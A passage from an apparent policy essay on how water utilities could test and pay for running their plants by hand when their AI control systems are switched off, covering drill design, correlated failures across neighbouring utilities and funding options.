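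A three-day test also cannot show what three months would be like. Staff can put off repairs, paperwork and holidays for three days, but in a long emergency some would fall ill or have to look after their families. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that isolated systems miss security updates. Everyone in the test also knew that the equipment was sound and that the AI would be back on the fourth day. If the AI were switched off because people suspected it, staff would have to decide which readings and machines to trust, and a few false gauge readings simulate that poorly.

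The most serious omission is that only one utility lost its AI. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each have 30 trained people and an agreement to borrow nine more from the others. If they hold their tests in different weeks, all ten can pass by showing that they have the 39 people they need. If all ten lose the same AI system on the same day, none will have anyone to lend, and each will be back to 30 people and 7.5 days. The utilities would also compete for contractors, fuel and chemicals, as the Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to do in a crisis.

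Disconnecting all ten utilities at once would be the most realistic test, but few officials would risk a whole region's water for a drill. A safer approach is to forbid outside help during each utility's own test. A regulator could then collect the ten emergency plans and count how often each contractor, generator and chemical store appears in them. It could also have all ten utilities telephone their suppliers at the same hour, ask for urgent help and record what each supplier could really promise. These tests wouldn't interrupt anyone's water, but they would still miss failures that begin outside the water industry, such as a power cut that also stops the telephones, so some exercises have to include other industries. MITRE recommends that state and local governments work with companies on such scenarios.

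### What idle capacity costs, and who might pay

The utility in the example needs nine more trained people. If each costs $100,000 a year, and tests, spare controllers and extra chemicals cost another $300,000, the total is $1.2 million a year, or $30 for each of 40,000 households. Most people would probably accept that for a reliable water supply.

A small town would find it much harder. A utility with 1,000 households might need only two more people and $50,000 of equipment and testing, but this would cost each household $250 a year. Utilities in the towns with the least money would have the highest cost per household. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls such utilities "cyber-poor". Its *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) describes a 100-day project, due to end on 10 December, to find practical help for them. One idea is a "Day Without Internet" drill,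 which needs little new technology and would at least show a small operator what stops working.

The nine extra staff could repair pipes and replace meters on ordinary days, as long as they also spend regular shifts running the plant by hand. Those shifts still produce water, so the utility loses only the difference in efficiency between manual and automated operation. Keeping old equipment can also be cheap. Patrick Gillespie, a consultant quoted in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), points out that operational technology is much older than the internet. A utility could leave its hand-operated valves in place when it installs motorised ones.

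CI Fortify does not settle who should pay for the rest, as ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* notes. In March 2026 New York adopted cybersecurity rules for water systems and offered $2.5 million in grants to help smaller utilities comply. Even if the state allowed utilities to spend the grants on manual operation, the $2.5 million would cover the hypothetical utility's costs for only about two years.

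Customers are the obvious source of funding, because they would suffer most of the harm. In the earlier example of a water company that cut its manual crew, customers bore $200 million of the $240 million loss. A regulator could let utilities recover the cost of manual fallback through water bills, with a national subsidy for small towns. Where the critical customer is a military base, the defence budget could reasonably contribute. AI suppliers could also pay, through a levy or contracts requiring them to fund an annual drill, although they would probably pass some of the cost on through higher prices.

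Funders should ask for a measured result, because a utility that is paid to write a plan has little reason to find out whether the plan works. But if they paid only for good results, a utility that failed its test would lose the money it needed to train people. A grant could pay for the test whatever the outcome, provided the utility reports its manual capacity to the regulator and spends the next year's money on the weakest part.
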